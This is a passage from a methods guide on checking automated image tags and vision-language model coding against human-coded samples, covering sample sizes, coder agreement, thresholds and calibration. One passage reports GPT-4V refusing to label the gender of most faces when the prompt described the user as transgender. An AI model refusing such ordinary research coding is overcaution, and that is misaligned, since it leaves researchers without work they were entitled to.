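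All the models scored higher on the expert set, by 0.03 to 0.08 according to the discussion. (The results section gives 0.3 to 0.8, which can't be right, because adding 0.3 to Gemini's score for animals would take it above 1.) Popular pictures seem to be easier to classify, so a researcher who tests a tool only on popular posts will overestimate how well it does on the rest.

The gap between Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and the best open-weight model was 0–8%, which is small enough to accept in order to keep private pictures on one's own computer. But Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4 mini, the two commercial models in the test, were small, cheap versions, and the companies' best models may have a larger lead over open-weight ones.

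A bigger model isn't always better. The open-weight Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) matched or beat GPT-5.4 mini on several dimensions, and it beat the 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. *Zero-Shot Protest Event Detection with Images and Large Multimodal Models* (2025) tested older models on 26,142 protest pictures and a million random ones from Twitter. The larger models were better at ruling out pictures without protests but did not find significantly more of the real protests.

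### How much the prompt matters

Prasse and colleagues tried nine kinds of prompt. A bare list of categories worked best for identifying the type of picture, presumably because "meme" and "infographic" need little explanation. The other four dimensions benefited from explanations and examples. The gain was largest for consequences. The paper puts it at about 0.3, but that figure needs checking, given the decimal error elsewhere. Defining the dimension as a whole also helped for climate action, the most abstract dimension. Telling the model where in the picture to look made no consistent difference.

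They also used a language model to paraphrase the prompts. Most models' scores hardly changed, but the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gave very different results for different versions of the same prompt. The only way to find out how sensitive a model is to wording is to try several paraphrases on pictures that people have already coded.

Telling the models in the prompt to think step by step lowered accuracy on most dimensions. The exception was the most detailed prompt for climate action and consequences, where results also varied more. Many newer models also have a built-in reasoning mode, but Gemini ran with minimal reasoning and GPT-5.4 mini with none, so the study provides little evidence about how more built-in reasoning would affect accuracy.

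In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) asked models to count things in altered versions of familiar pictures, such as an Adidas-like logo with a fourth stripe. The models tended to give the number from the familiar version instead of the number in the picture. Accuracy rose to about 40% as the models reasoned for longer, then fell with still longer reasoning. The same error can occur when a codebook requires a model to distinguish an unusual case from a familiar one.

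Prompt details that seem irrelevant to the picture can also change the results. Luo and colleagues used GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model, to code the gender of 630 faces, and added a sentence to the prompt describing the user. When the user was described as White and transgender, the model refused to answer for 56% of the faces. It refused much less often when the user was described as a man or a woman. Research prompts should therefore leave out personal details that the task doesn't need.

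The best way to improve a prompt is often to improve the codebook. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated the text coding from 14 political science papers with 13 language models, three trained human coders and 165 crowd workers. The recent models agreed with the trained coders about as well as those coders agreed with each other, and people and models disagreed mostly on the same texts. Clearer coding rules reduced disagreement among both. The study didn't test pictures, but the same probably applies to them, so if several models disagree about a picture, the definition may be unclear.

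### Right totals from wrong labels

Most studies report shares, such as the percentage of pictures that show a protest. Prasse and colleagues argue that a model can get these shares right even when it often mislabels individual pictures, which is possible if the errors cancel out.

Suppose $N$ pictures really belong to a category and the model puts $D$ pictures in it. The number of correct ones is both $D \times \text{precision}$ and $N \times \text{recall}$, so

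$$\frac{D}{N}=\frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}$$

The total is right only if precision and recall are equal, which means the model wrongly adds exactly as many pictures as it misses.

Prasse and colleagues compared the model's shares with the confirmed ones using the total variation distance, which is the smallest share of pictures that would have to change category for the two to match. In the larger set, the distance was 2% for animals and 9% for type, but 40% for climate action, 44% for setting and 46% for consequences. The claim therefore fails for three of the five dimensions. On the expert set, the distance falls to 11% for climate action and setting, but is still 39% for consequences. The paper advises caution for climate action and consequences, but the abstract makes the claim without that limit.

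The overall shares for animals could hardly be far off, because about 94% of the pictures have no animals and the model labelled 97% of all pictures correctly. So even this result doesn't show that wrong labels can still give right totals. The rarer categories did much worse. For example, going by the precision and recall in the appendix, the model counted about 275 fish pictures when there were 450. The labels for type are a better example of errors cancelling out, since 16% were wrong and the shares were off by only 9%. But a researcher counting posters and event invitations would have found about 4,500 instead of 2,750.

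The model's errors in Prasse and colleagues' error analysis seem systematic. The model mistook pets for farm animals but not the reverse, and errors in only one direction can't cancel out. Prasse and colleagues nevertheless take the good match for animals and type as a sign that the errors are not systematic.

Pipal and colleagues found the same weakness in video. They tested six open-weight models on German TikTok news, videos with and without hate speech, and sitcom clips. Inputs included the speech as text and the video itself. Even with the input that gave each model its best F1 score, 45% of the estimated shares differed from the human coders' by more than ten points. That input also came closest to the human-coded result in only 17 of 42 comparisons of regression coefficients. A researcher who picks a tool by its F1 score alone may therefore pick the wrong one for estimating a share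 or a relationship.

When content is rare, even a tiny false-positive rate can greatly inflate its estimated share of a collection. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives the example of content that makes up 0.1% of a collection. A model with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate would flag 0.19% of the collection, almost twice the true share.

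The overall share can be correct even when the model makes errors within groups. Suppose researchers use a model to detect professional dress in 1,000 photographs of women politicians and 1,000 of men politicians.

| | Really show it | Missed | Wrongly added | Model's count | True share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 300 | 60 | 20 | 260 | 30% | 26% |
| Men | 300 | 20 | 60 | 340 | 30% | 34% |
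| All | 600 | 80 | 80 | 600 | 30% | 30% |

The model's overall share is exactly right, but it shows a false gap of eight points between women and men. Another model that missed 50 pictures in each group and added none would measure 25% for both, so it would get the overall share wrong but correctly show no difference. The better tool therefore depends on whether the study is measuring the overall share or the difference between groups.

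The same reasoning applies to trends. If recall is 80% and the false-positive rate is 5%, and both stay the same, the measured share rises by 0.75 percentage points for every point of real increase. A real rise of 10 points is then measured as 7.5, which is too small but in the right direction. This is the strongest argument for using a model with moderate accuracy. It no longer holds if the error rates change over time, for example because memes replace news photographs.

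*Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (Licht, 2025) gives evidence that error rates differ between groups. A 2026 version of the study tested how well models rate emotional arousal, or how agitated a speaker is, in videos. In each of two datasets, all but one of the models underestimated arousal more for men than for women. In recordings of parliamentary debates, the models' ratings correlated at most moderately with human ratings. A comparison based on the models' ratings would make women look more agitated, relative to men, than human raters thought they were.

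In *Perceive, Refine, Reason*, Qi and Ling (2026) recommend measuring precision and recall for each category before using any totals. Researchers can then use these measurements to correct the totals. Qi and Ling suggest that a category with 93% precision and an F1 score of 55% may still be good enough for comparing groups. Those figures imply a recall of about 39%, so the comparison is safe only if the model misses the same proportion of true cases in every group.

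### Gender, race and emotion

Luo and colleagues compared GPT-4V with human coders on 87 pictures, each showing a single face. GPT-4V correctly identified 96% of the women and 97% of the men, while DeepFace, an open-source face-analysis library, identified only 44% and 42%. Random guessing between two categories would get about 50% right, so something may have gone wrong with the test of DeepFace. GPT-4V also failed to recognise any of the faces that the coders considered angry, afraid or sad, which a check of gender alone would not have revealed.

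*Bias in the Picture* (Narayanan, Khazaie and Raza, 2025) tested 15 vision-language models on 1,343 questions, each paired with a news picture, and used GPT-4o to score the answers. Questions about race were harder for the models. Nine scored below 70% on them, while the best model reached 92% on occupation. A language model drafted the reference answers and five people checked them, so a high score means agreement with those answers, which may differ from the pictured person's real job.

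Accurate answers could also contain stereotypes. InternVL2.5 was 91.6% accurate on questions about occupation but had the second-worst bias score of the 15 models on them. GPT-4o also assigned the bias score, which penalises assumptions about people that the picture doesn't support. Researchers who ask for a single category won't see these assumptions written out, but the assumptions may still affect the model's choice.

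*Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested models on about 2,000 portraits from FairFace, a collection of faces labelled by race and gender, with equal numbers for each combination of seven racial groups and two genders. Diffusion models, which produce an answer by refining it as a whole, recognised race less accurately than standard models, which write one word at a time. Here too, accuracy means agreement with the existing labels, not with how the people describe themselves.

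### Which tool to start with

For most new studies, a vision-language model with a codebook is the best starting point, because the researcher can define the construct directly. An open-weight model makes sense if the pictures are private or if other researchers need to repeat the analysis exactly. A tagging service is useful for everyday objects in its vocabulary, for exploring an unfamiliar collection, and for continuing an older series of measurements. Training a classifier is worth the work if a large set of labelled pictures already exists or if better definitions no longer improve the other tools' results.

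Researchers can also combine tools. Qi and Ling used an object detector to find candidates for nine categories, such as flags, suits and podiums, and a second model to trace their outlines. A vision-language model then accepted, rejected or relabelled each candidate. With the strongest detector, this raised precision by 43.3 points. They applied the method to 103,920 Facebook pictures from members of the US Congress and found that more conservative members showed larger US flags, a difference that a "flag" tag could not have revealed because it doesn't record size. Their test set had only 105 pictures with 220 objects, or about 24 objects per category, so the error rates for single categories are uncertain.

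## Building a human-coded sample to check the tags against

Suppose a tool finds 21 of 24 flags in a test set like Qi and Ling's. Its recall there is 88%, but its recall in the whole collection could be between about 69% and 96%. To narrow the range, researchers need a larger *reference sample*, a subset of the images that people code by hand to check the tags against.

### How many images to code

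For a random sample of $n$ images, the usual 95% margin of error $d$ around a share $p$ is $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Solving for $n$ gives

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

For a precision near 0.9 and a margin of 3 percentage points, the required sample is 3.8416 × 0.09 / 0.0009, or 385 images after rounding up. All 385 must carry the tag, because precision is the share of tagged images that are tagged correctly. The required sample falls to about 140 images for a margin of 5 points and rises to 865 for a margin of 2 points.

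Pollsters also use samples of 385, to estimate a share near 50% to within 5 points. The match is a coincidence, and it can mislead researchers checking rare tags. If a tag appears on 2% of a collection, a random sample of 385 images will include only about eight with that tag.

Estimating recall takes much more coding. It needs 385 images that really show the thing, and researchers don't know in advance which ones those are. If the thing appears in 2% of images, they have to code about 385 / 0.02 = 19,250 random images to find enough. At the pace of Bosch and colleagues' coder, that would take one person 370 hours.

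Some researchers choose a percentage of the collection instead. For *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of posts about US elections, crowd workers coded 1,000 posts, about 1% of the total. The paper cites simulations suggesting that 1% is enough if the coders agree well. But the margin of error depends on the number of coded items and hardly at all on the size of the collection. In a collection of 10,000 photographs, a 1% sample is 100 photographs, and only about two of them would show something that appears in 2% of the collection.

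The formula also assumes that the images are independent, but ten pictures of one rally from the same account are not. If a service misses the protest in one of them, it will probably miss it in others. The standard adjustment is to multiply $n$ by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of images per account and $\rho$ measures how similar the errors within an account are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 20 images per politician and a $\rho$ of only 0.05, the 385 images become about 750. Taking fewer images from more accounts usually reduces the total number that people need to code.

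### Oversampling rare cases

Few projects can code 19,000 images to get one recall figure. Dividing the collection by what the service returned, then coding a larger fraction of the groups where the rare subject is likely to appear, reduces the number of images to code. The invented example below has 100,000 images. The middle group contains images whose "protest" score was below the threshold, which is one more reason to store all the scores.

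| Group | Images | Coded at random | Weight | Protests found | Estimated protests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged "protest" | 2,000 | 400 | 5 | 360 | 1,800 |
| Low score for "protest" | 3,000 | 500 | 6 | 20 | 120 |
| No score for "protest" | 95,000 | 1,000 | 95 | 1 | 95 |

Each group's weight is the number of images in the group divided by the number coded, so each coded image in the bottom row stands for 95. Precision is 360 out of 400, or 90%. Recall is 1,800 out of an estimated 2,015 protests, or 89%. Without the weights, recall would seem to be 360 out of 381, or 94%.

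Here people code 1,900 images instead of 19,250, but the recall figure is much less certain. Finding one protest in 1,000 images from the bottom group is compatible with that group containing from two to about 530 protests, so recall could be anywhere from 94% down to 73%. Any extra coding should therefore go mostly to the bottom group. Researchers could also use a second tool to find images in that group that are likely to show protests, and sample those more heavily.

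Weighting a human-coded sample to match the real distribution of scores can change a study's conclusion. For *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people scored 168 images to check an automatic judge. The sample had equal numbers of images for each score the judge could give, so rare scores were overrepresented. In that sample, the judge agreed with individual coders slightly more than the coders agreed with one another on average. After the researchers weighted the images, the judge agreed with the coders slightly less than the average human did.

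The same study shows why each group in a comparison needs its own sample size. It had only 21 coded images per experimental condition, so it could not have detected a bias smaller than about 0.45 on the scoring scale in any one condition. Several of the effects it reports are smaller than that. To compare recall for women and men, researchers need about 385 true cases of each. Even then, the margin of error for the difference is about 4.2 points, because both recall estimates are uncertain. Researchers should store the weights with the codes, since they will need the weights again to correct their results for tagging errors.

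### Piloting the codebook

A codebook that seems clear to its author may not be clear to anyone else. In a pilot, two or three people code perhaps 50 images that are not in the reference sample, compare their answers and revise the rules. They then repeat the exercise with new images.

Coders need rules even for a label as simple as "bird". Parrish, Hao and colleagues (2024, *Is a picture of a bird a bird?*) asked professional raters in the United States, Canada and India whether a label applied to an image. Most of the American raters accepted one drawing as a bird, most of the Canadians rejected it, and all the Indian raters were unsure. Other difficult cases included a sports mascot and a whole roast chicken. The images came from a contest to find pictures that image classifiers get wrong, so an ordinary collection would have fewer such cases, but the codebook still needs a rule on whether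 drawings count.

Coders also need an "unsure" option. In the same study, "unsure" was the most common answer for about 2,000 of the 10,668 image-label pairs. Prasse and colleagues instead told workers to answer "No" if the setting of a picture was unclear. That may explain some of the many setting labels that workers did not confirm, since a "No" could mean either that the label was wrong or that the setting was unclear.

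A pilot can also catch mistakes in the coding form. In the same study's appendix, the questions about climate action have the heading "Check for Climate change consequences". If the workers saw that heading, some of them may have answered the wrong question.

### Preparing the coders

Training can be short for flags but has to be much longer for social categories. Narayanan and colleagues gave their ten experts a 10-hour course before they checked labels for age, gender, race and occupation. The human coders in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* had no training or pilot and did not reconcile their answers, so their agreement probably understates what a trained team could achieve.

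Crowd workers need screening as well. The first workers recruited for *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* often marked every answer true or every answer false. This stopped once the researchers accepted only workers with a long record of approved tasks.

Coders should label the pictures alone, in random order, and without seeing the machine's tags. They should also know as little as possible about each picture's source. Oschatz, Sältzer and Stier (2023), in *Establishing standards for human-annotated samples applied in supervised machine learning*, recommend software that shows one social media post at a time and hides its source, so that coders can't favor their own party. Hiding the source is harder with photographs, because a well-known politician's face reveals it.

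If the budget allows, three people should code every image so that a majority can settle disagreements. For 385 images, this takes about 22 hours in total at the pace of Bosch and colleagues' coder. In a larger sample, three people can code a random subset and one person can code the rest, provided the three agree well.

### Measuring agreement with Krippendorff's alpha

Raw agreement is the share of images to which coders give the same code, and it is misleading when a category is rare. Two people who each label 2% of pictures as protests completely at random will agree on 96% of them. *Krippendorff's alpha* corrects for this by comparing the observed disagreement $D_o$ with the disagreement $D_e$ that chance would produce:

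$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two coders look at ten pictures. Both see a protest in picture 1, only coder A sees one in picture 2, only coder B sees one in picture 3, and neither sees one in the other seven. They disagree on two of the ten pictures, so $D_o$ is 0.2.

For $D_e$, imagine putting all 20 codes, 4 yes and 16 no, into a bag and drawing two without putting the first one back. The chance that they differ is

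$$D_e = 2\times\frac{4}{20}\times\frac{16}{19}\approx 0.337$$

Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.2/0.337, or 0.41. If the coders had instead agreed on four protests and four other pictures, and disagreed on the remaining two (one each way), their raw agreement would still be 80%, but alpha would be 0.62.

Alpha also works with more than two coders and with missing codes. For ordered answers, such as the number of people in a picture, a weighted version can treat a disagreement between two and three as smaller than one between two and ten. In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio consider weighted coefficients more suitable for many tasks, but warn that their values are even harder to interpret.

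Real studies have much bigger gaps between raw agreement and alpha. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, coders agreed on "satire" 92% of the time, but alpha was only 0.11. In four of the studies that *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* repeated, fewer than 14% of the labels were positive, and raw agreement was above 85% while alpha was below 0.45. A low alpha for a rare category is a real warning, not just a product of the formula, because coders can agree on most pictures while disagreeing about the few positives that recall depends on. In the ten-picture example, the coders agreed on only one of the three pictures that either of them called a protest.

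Alpha has no single required minimum. ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, a guide to coding software, lists 0.667, 0.8 and 0.9 as possible minimums. Testing for an alpha of at least 0.8 with two coders and four equally common codes takes at least 139 codings at the 5% significance level. In *Cross-replication Reliability*, Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021) call fixed minimums unreasonable for subjective questions put to crowds with different cultures and training. According to *Statistical Power in Content Analysis Designs* (2021), the agreement a study needs depends on its sample size, the effect size and what coders do when uncertain. For tagging, 0.8 is a good target for visible objects. If alpha is below 0.667, revising the codebook is usually better than recruiting more coders.

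### Settling disagreements

Taking the majority answer is simple and works well when coders make independent mistakes. If each of three coders is right 90% of the time, the majority is right 97% of the time. But if all three misread the same pictures for the same reason, the majority is no better than one coder.

Discussion can help coders label difficult images more accurately, because one coder may have noticed something the others missed. Narayanan and colleagues required a consensus on every label. The most senior or most confident coder may sway the others, so coders should record their answers before they talk, and researchers should calculate alpha from those first answers.

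Keeping only the images on which all coders agree is the worst option, because it removes the hard cases from the test. Oschatz and colleagues simulated five coders with different kinds of errors and used their codes to train and test a classifier. When alpha was 0.4 and the coders shared a bias, keeping only unanimous cases inflated the measured F1 score by 0.15 to 0.2 on average, and by up to 0.5 in the worst runs. Using the majority answer is safer, since it made the classifier look slightly worse than it was.

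### Showing coders the machine's tags

The quickest way to check tags is to show people an image with its tags and ask which ones are right. Prasse and colleagues did this by printing the automatic label in yellow in the corner of each picture. Schwemmer and colleagues also used crowd workers to check tags, in a study of American politicians' photographs.

The best evidence that this design steers coders comes from text. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran a preregistered experiment in which 410 people assigned themes to quotes from community conversations. Only some participants saw suggestions from a language model. They felt more confident and often accepted the suggestions, which significantly changed the distribution of labels. The model scored significantly higher when tested against their labels than against labels from people who had seen no suggestions.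 The suggestions didn't save time either. In the main dataset, people took 54 seconds per quote without suggestions and 66 to 91 seconds with them, although those who saw suggestions also had to answer an extra question about them.

Parrish and colleagues compared two ways of asking people to check image labels, "is the label in the image?" and "is the machine correct?". The verdict changed for 35.8% of 8,326 pairs of images and labels. Almost all the changes were to or from "ambiguous", and only 15 pairs switched between a clear yes and a clear no. Agreement between raters (alpha) was 0.47 for the direct question and 0.20 for the question about the machine. Part of that difference must have causes other than wording, because different people answered the two questions and the set used for the machine question left out many of the easier images. The experiment shows that wording matters,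 but not that people generally side with the machine.

Even with perfectly independent coders, this design can give precision but not recall, because nobody asks them about things the machine missed.

Letting coders write their own words has the opposite problem. *Posthoc Verification and the Fallibility of the Ground Truth* (2021), which deals with text, objects to tests that require a machine to match subjective human wording exactly. A coder who writes "car" hasn't shown that the tag "vehicle" is wrong. Coders also leave out things they have seen, so a missing word doesn't prove the thing is absent from the picture.

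*Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) uses a compromise in which reviewers judged evidence that three models had proposed about an image, without knowing which model had proposed what or what the automatic verdict was. They could also add evidence of their own. Reviewers can therefore catch what the models missed, but those with a long list to check may not look hard for anything else.

For a study with a defined construct, the best design is to mix tagged and untagged images and ask coders the same question about each one, such as "Does this picture show a protest?" Coders then know what to look for but not how the service tagged the image. Free descriptions are more useful before the study, for finding out what the service's vocabulary leaves out.

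### How people and services describe the same faces

For *Social B(eye)as* (2019), Barlas, Kyriakou and colleagues had crowd workers in India and the United States describe 597 portraits in their own words, using ten words or short phrases per portrait. Three workers in each country described each portrait. The portraits came from the Chicago Face Database, a set of photographs made for psychological research. Everyone pictured wears the same grey T-shirt in front of a white background. In 2018, the researchers also sent the portraits to six tagging services: Amazon, Clarifai, Google, Imagga, Microsoft and IBM's Watson tagging service, since discontinued.

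Each service used between 32 and 95 different tags for the whole set, while the Indian workers used 1,626 and the Americans 1,567. Some of this difference comes from the task, because a worker who has to fill ten boxes for a plain portrait will eventually write something like "jewelry free". But the gap was uneven across subjects. The Indian workers used 135 different tags for race, ethnicity, nationality or religion and the Americans used 86, while the six services together used one. A researcher who compared only the tags the services returned with what coders saw would not notice that a whole subject was missing.

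The services also differed. For one portrait of a woman, Google returned tags for parts of the face, such as "eyebrow" and "chin", while Clarifai added judgements such as "cute" and "friendly". Microsoft's tags for her included "woman", "man" and "donut". Clarifai gave every portrait at least one tag for something abstract, such as a personality trait or a mood, while Amazon and Microsoft gave no such tags.

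Human descriptions change too. In *It's About Time*, Christoforou, Barlas and Otterbacher (2021) repeated the American part of the task in May and June 2020, about 18 months after the original, with the same portraits, instructions and pay but different workers. (They date the original to December 2018, while the first paper gives October.)

Workers used a tag such as "overweight" or "plump" for 43 of the portraits in 2018 and 77 in 2020. Tags for nationality also became more common. Workers mentioned race more often than before for Black people and less often for White and Latino people. For skin colour, they moved from words like "pale" and "dark" towards "white", "black" and "brown".

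Christoforou and colleagues suggest that the pandemic and the Black Lives Matter protests affected what workers thought worth mentioning. That is plausible for the words about race, but tags for symptoms and general health did not become more common during the pandemic. Because the workers were different, the study can't show what caused the changes. Answers to a fixed question, such as whether a picture contains a dog, probably change much less than free descriptions. Still, researchers who add new images to an old study should have the new coders recode some of the old images as well. Otherwise, they could mistake a change in the coders for a change in the tags.

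### When the human codes are wrong

Mistakes in the reference sample can make a perfect tool look bad. Suppose 200 of 10,000 pictures show a protest and a service tags exactly those 200, so its true precision and recall are both 100%. A human coder misses 10% of the protests and wrongly codes 1% of the other pictures as protests. The coder therefore labels 278 pictures as protests, 180 correctly and 98 wrongly. Measured against these codes, the service has a precision of 90% (180 of 200) and a recall of 65% (180 of 278).

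Song, Tolochko and colleagues (2020) studied this problem in *In Validations We Trust?* using large-scale simulations of automated text analysis. Because they created the data, they knew the correct answers and could compare a tool's true performance with its performance against simulated human coders. Researchers were substantially more likely to reach the wrong conclusion about a tool when nobody had ensured the quality of the human coding. The simulations covered text, but the same arithmetic applies to images.

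Oschatz and colleagues separate random slips, such as those of a tired coder, from individual coders' biases and biases that all coders share. Individual biases can cancel out, and in the simulation they did less damage than random slips. Shared biases are the most dangerous because alpha can't detect them. If every coder codes every crowd with flags as a protest, alpha will be high even though the codes are wrong, and a service that makes the same mistake will look very accurate.

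Five people coded a sample for *KnowVis* (2026), a test of image-generating models. Their alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.77, and they split three to two on only 7% of the items. The paper rightly notes that such agreement doesn't prove each label is correct. To look for shared mistakes, researchers can include some pictures whose content they know from another source, such as a news agency's record of the event. They can also recruit coders with different backgrounds. For *Whose Values Are Generated?*, people familiar with the language and culture reviewed the images generated from Chinese or Hindi prompts.

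### Perceived and self-reported gender

For a tag such as "woman", researchers have to choose whether the human code records perceived gender, as judged by coders from the picture, or self-reported gender, as stated by the person pictured. The labels for Narayanan and colleagues' news pictures record perceptions, while the people in the Chicago Face Database reported their own gender and race.

Suppose a service tags a short-haired woman as "man", and all three coders also take her for a man. The tag is correct if the standard is perceived gender but wrong if it is self-reported gender. Such errors are more likely for people whose appearance doesn't fit the coders' expectations, so a test against perceived gender can miss errors among the people for whom the tags work worst.

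Perceived gender is the right standard for a study of how voters react to pictures of candidates, since voters also judge by what they see. A study of how often parties show their women members needs self-reported gender, which researchers can often take from official biographies. They may have no way to learn the self-reported gender of strangers in the background, in which case the study should call its variable "perceived gender" and report how well the coders agreed.

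Race raises the same problem. Christoforou and colleagues point out that the people listed as Asian in the Chicago Face Database include some of South Asian heritage, whom American workers may not have thought of as Asian. Self-reports are also limited to the answers on the form. The database offered two genders, so researchers can't use it to test how a tagging service treats people who are neither men nor women.

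## Measuring how accurate the tags are

Once people have coded the reference sample, the simplest way to compare their codes with the tags is *accuracy*, the share of pictures on which the two agree. Accuracy is almost useless for rare things. Suppose 200 of 10,000 pictures show a protest, and a service finds half of them and wrongly tags 0.5% of the others. Its accuracy is about 98.5%, even though it misses half the protest pictures.

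| | Tagged "protest" | Not tagged "protest" |
|---|---|---|
| Shows a protest | 100 | 100 |
| Shows no protest | 49 | 9,751 |

The service tags 9,851 pictures correctly, an accuracy of 98.5%. But a program that never tagged anything as a protest would be correct for 9,800 of them, or 98%. Precision and recall are much more informative. The service's precision is 67%, so a third of its protest tags are wrong, and its recall is only 50%, so it misses half of the protest pictures. Researchers need both figures because a tag can have high precision and low recall, as Schwemmer and colleagues found with politicians' photographs.

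Hall, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reliable Assessments of Demographic Disparities in Multi-Label Image Classifiers*, give the formula behind this problem. If $\alpha$ is the share of pictures that show the thing, $r$ is recall and $f$ is the false-positive rate, then

$$\text{accuracy}=\alpha r+(1-\alpha)(1-f)$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.02, raising recall from 50% to a perfect 100% would add only one percentage point to accuracy.

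### Separate figures for each tag

Suppose the same service also returns "person" for 5,000 pictures and is right about 4,750 of them. Pooling the two tags gives 4,850 correct out of 5,149, a precision of 94%. That is close to the figure for "person" (95%) but far too high for "protest". Averaging the two precision figures equally gives 81%, which doesn't describe either tag. The researcher therefore has to calculate precision and recall for every tag the study relies on. If a rule combines several tags into one variable, the figures for that variable matter most.

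Some words also have more meanings than others. In Visual Genome, a public collection of labelled pictures, Hall and colleagues found that "base" often meant a baseball base in pictures of men and the base of an object in pictures of women. The labellers also often called pairs of animals "mother" and "child". Neither problem would show up in an average over thousands of labels.

### Why results from other collections do not carry over

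Precision depends on how common the thing is:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\alpha r}{\alpha r+(1-\alpha)f}$$

In the example, 2% of the pictures show a protest and precision is 67%. With the same recall and false-positive rate, precision would be 96% if 20% of the pictures showed a protest, and 17% if only 0.2% did. A published precision for "protest" from a set of news photographs therefore doesn't apply to ordinary Instagram pictures, even if the service works equally well on both.

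A tagging service usually doesn't work equally well on two different sets of pictures, because recall and the false-positive rate depend on what the pictures look like. In December 2018, Van Asbroeck and Matthys tested seven systems on 185 photographs of food and drink common in Belgium (*Use of Different Food Image Recognition Platforms in Dietary Assessment*, 2020). Google's general-purpose service had a correct answer among its top five for 24% of the photographs, compared with 64% for a food model from Clarifai and 88% for Calorie Mama, a system made for food. Google's service often recognised a plate without identifying what was on it.

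Google's accuracy depended heavily on how the pictures were framed. When the researcher took well-lit pictures from a fixed angle with the whole plate in view, Google's top five tags included a correct answer for 7 of 31 pictures. When coworkers held the tablet however they liked, usually closer to the food, the top five included a correct answer for 16 of 31. The foods were the same, so a test on one style of photograph would have poorly predicted accuracy on the other.

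These results are too old to describe today's services. *Evaluating the Quality and Comparative Validity of Manual Food Logging* (2024) tested seven food apps on 22 pictures containing 39 food components. The best app identified 38 components and the two worst identified 18 each, so the choice of tool still mattered. Comparing the two studies can't show how much the technology improved, because they used different pictures and mostly different products.

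### Choosing a threshold from the reference sample

Suppose the researcher used a threshold of 0.7 for the protest tag. If the researcher has stored all the scores, they can also use the reference sample to estimate the results at other thresholds. The table gives these estimates for all 10,000 pictures.

| Threshold | Tagged | Right | Wrong | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
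| 0.9 | 50 | 46 | 4 | 92% | 23% | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 90 | 74 | 16 | 82% | 37% | 0.51 |
| 0.7 | 149 | 100 | 49 | 67% | 50% | 0.57 |
| 0.6 | 200 | 120 | 80 | 60% | 60% | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 290 | 152 | 138 | 52% | 76% | 0.62 |

The best threshold depends on what the tags are for. A researcher who wants examples of protests to study closely might choose 0.9, because almost every picture will be relevant. Those 50 pictures are probably not typical, though, since a service is likely to give its highest scores to large crowds with placards. If people will check every tagged picture, 0.5 is better, because they will find 152 protests by checking 290 pictures.

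A threshold of 0.6 gives the right total number of protests because the 80 wrong tags offset the 80 missed protests. The errors may not cancel out within each year or party, however. The threshold with the highest F1, 0.5, would make the total 45% too high.

Researchers should first decide on the goal, then choose the threshold using half of the reference sample and report precision and recall from the other half. Each tag should have its own threshold, because 0.7 may be strict for "protest" and lenient for "crowd".

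Thresholds also affect comparisons between tools, because their default settings differ. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Recognize Anything*, adjusted the thresholds by hand when they compared their free tagging model with others. They describe the model as competitive with Google's tagging service.

### Does a score of 0.8 mean right 80% of the time?

Confidence scores are *calibrated* if they match how often the tags are right, so that 80% of tags with a score of 0.8 are correct. To test this, researchers group the pictures by score and calculate the share of correct tags in each group.

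In the invented service's threshold table, subtracting the row for 0.9 from the row for 0.7 leaves 99 pictures with scores between 0.7 and 0.9, of which 54 show a protest. A score of about 0.8 therefore means that the tag is right about 55% of the time. In a larger collection, a random sample of about 246 pictures with scores near 0.8 would be enough to test, to within 5 percentage points, whether 80% of the tags are right.

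Researchers often plot the result as a *reliability diagram*, which *I Find Your Lack of Uncertainty in Computer Vision Disturbing* (2021) explains how to draw. Each group of pictures becomes a point, with its average score on the horizontal axis and its share of correct tags on the vertical axis. Points on the diagonal are perfectly calibrated, and points below it have scores that are too high. According to *Dynamic Correlation Learning and Regularization for Multi-Label Confidence Calibration* (2024), modern models are often overconfident in this way, and their scores are even less reliable for pictures with several objects.

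A researcher can still choose a good threshold from badly calibrated scores if tags with higher scores are right more often. Calibration matters more if the study treats the scores as probabilities, for example by adding them up to estimate the number of protests. The scores of the 290 pictures above 0.5 would add up to about 208 (assuming the scores in each 0.1-wide band average its midpoint), although only 152 of those pictures show a protest.

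The usual summary is the *expected calibration error*, the average gap between score and share correct:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert \text{acc}_b-\text{conf}_b\rvert$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of pictures in band $b$, $n$ is the total number of pictures, $\text{acc}_b$ is the share of pictures in the band that really show the thing, and $\text{conf}_b$ is the band's average score. For the 290 pictures in the five bands above 0.5, the error is 0.19, which is bad. If the calculation also includes the other 9,710 pictures, and their very low scores are about right, the error drops to 0.006, even though the scores for likely protests are just as misleading as before.

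In *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack*, Henning, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) found this problem in text classification, where most labels don't apply to most documents. Existing ways of grouping the scores underestimated the error, mainly reflected how common each label was, or left many groups with very few items. They propose a grouping that gives equal weight to cases where the label applies and cases where it doesn't. For image tags, a simpler precaution is to calculate the error only for pictures whose scores are high enough to affect the study.

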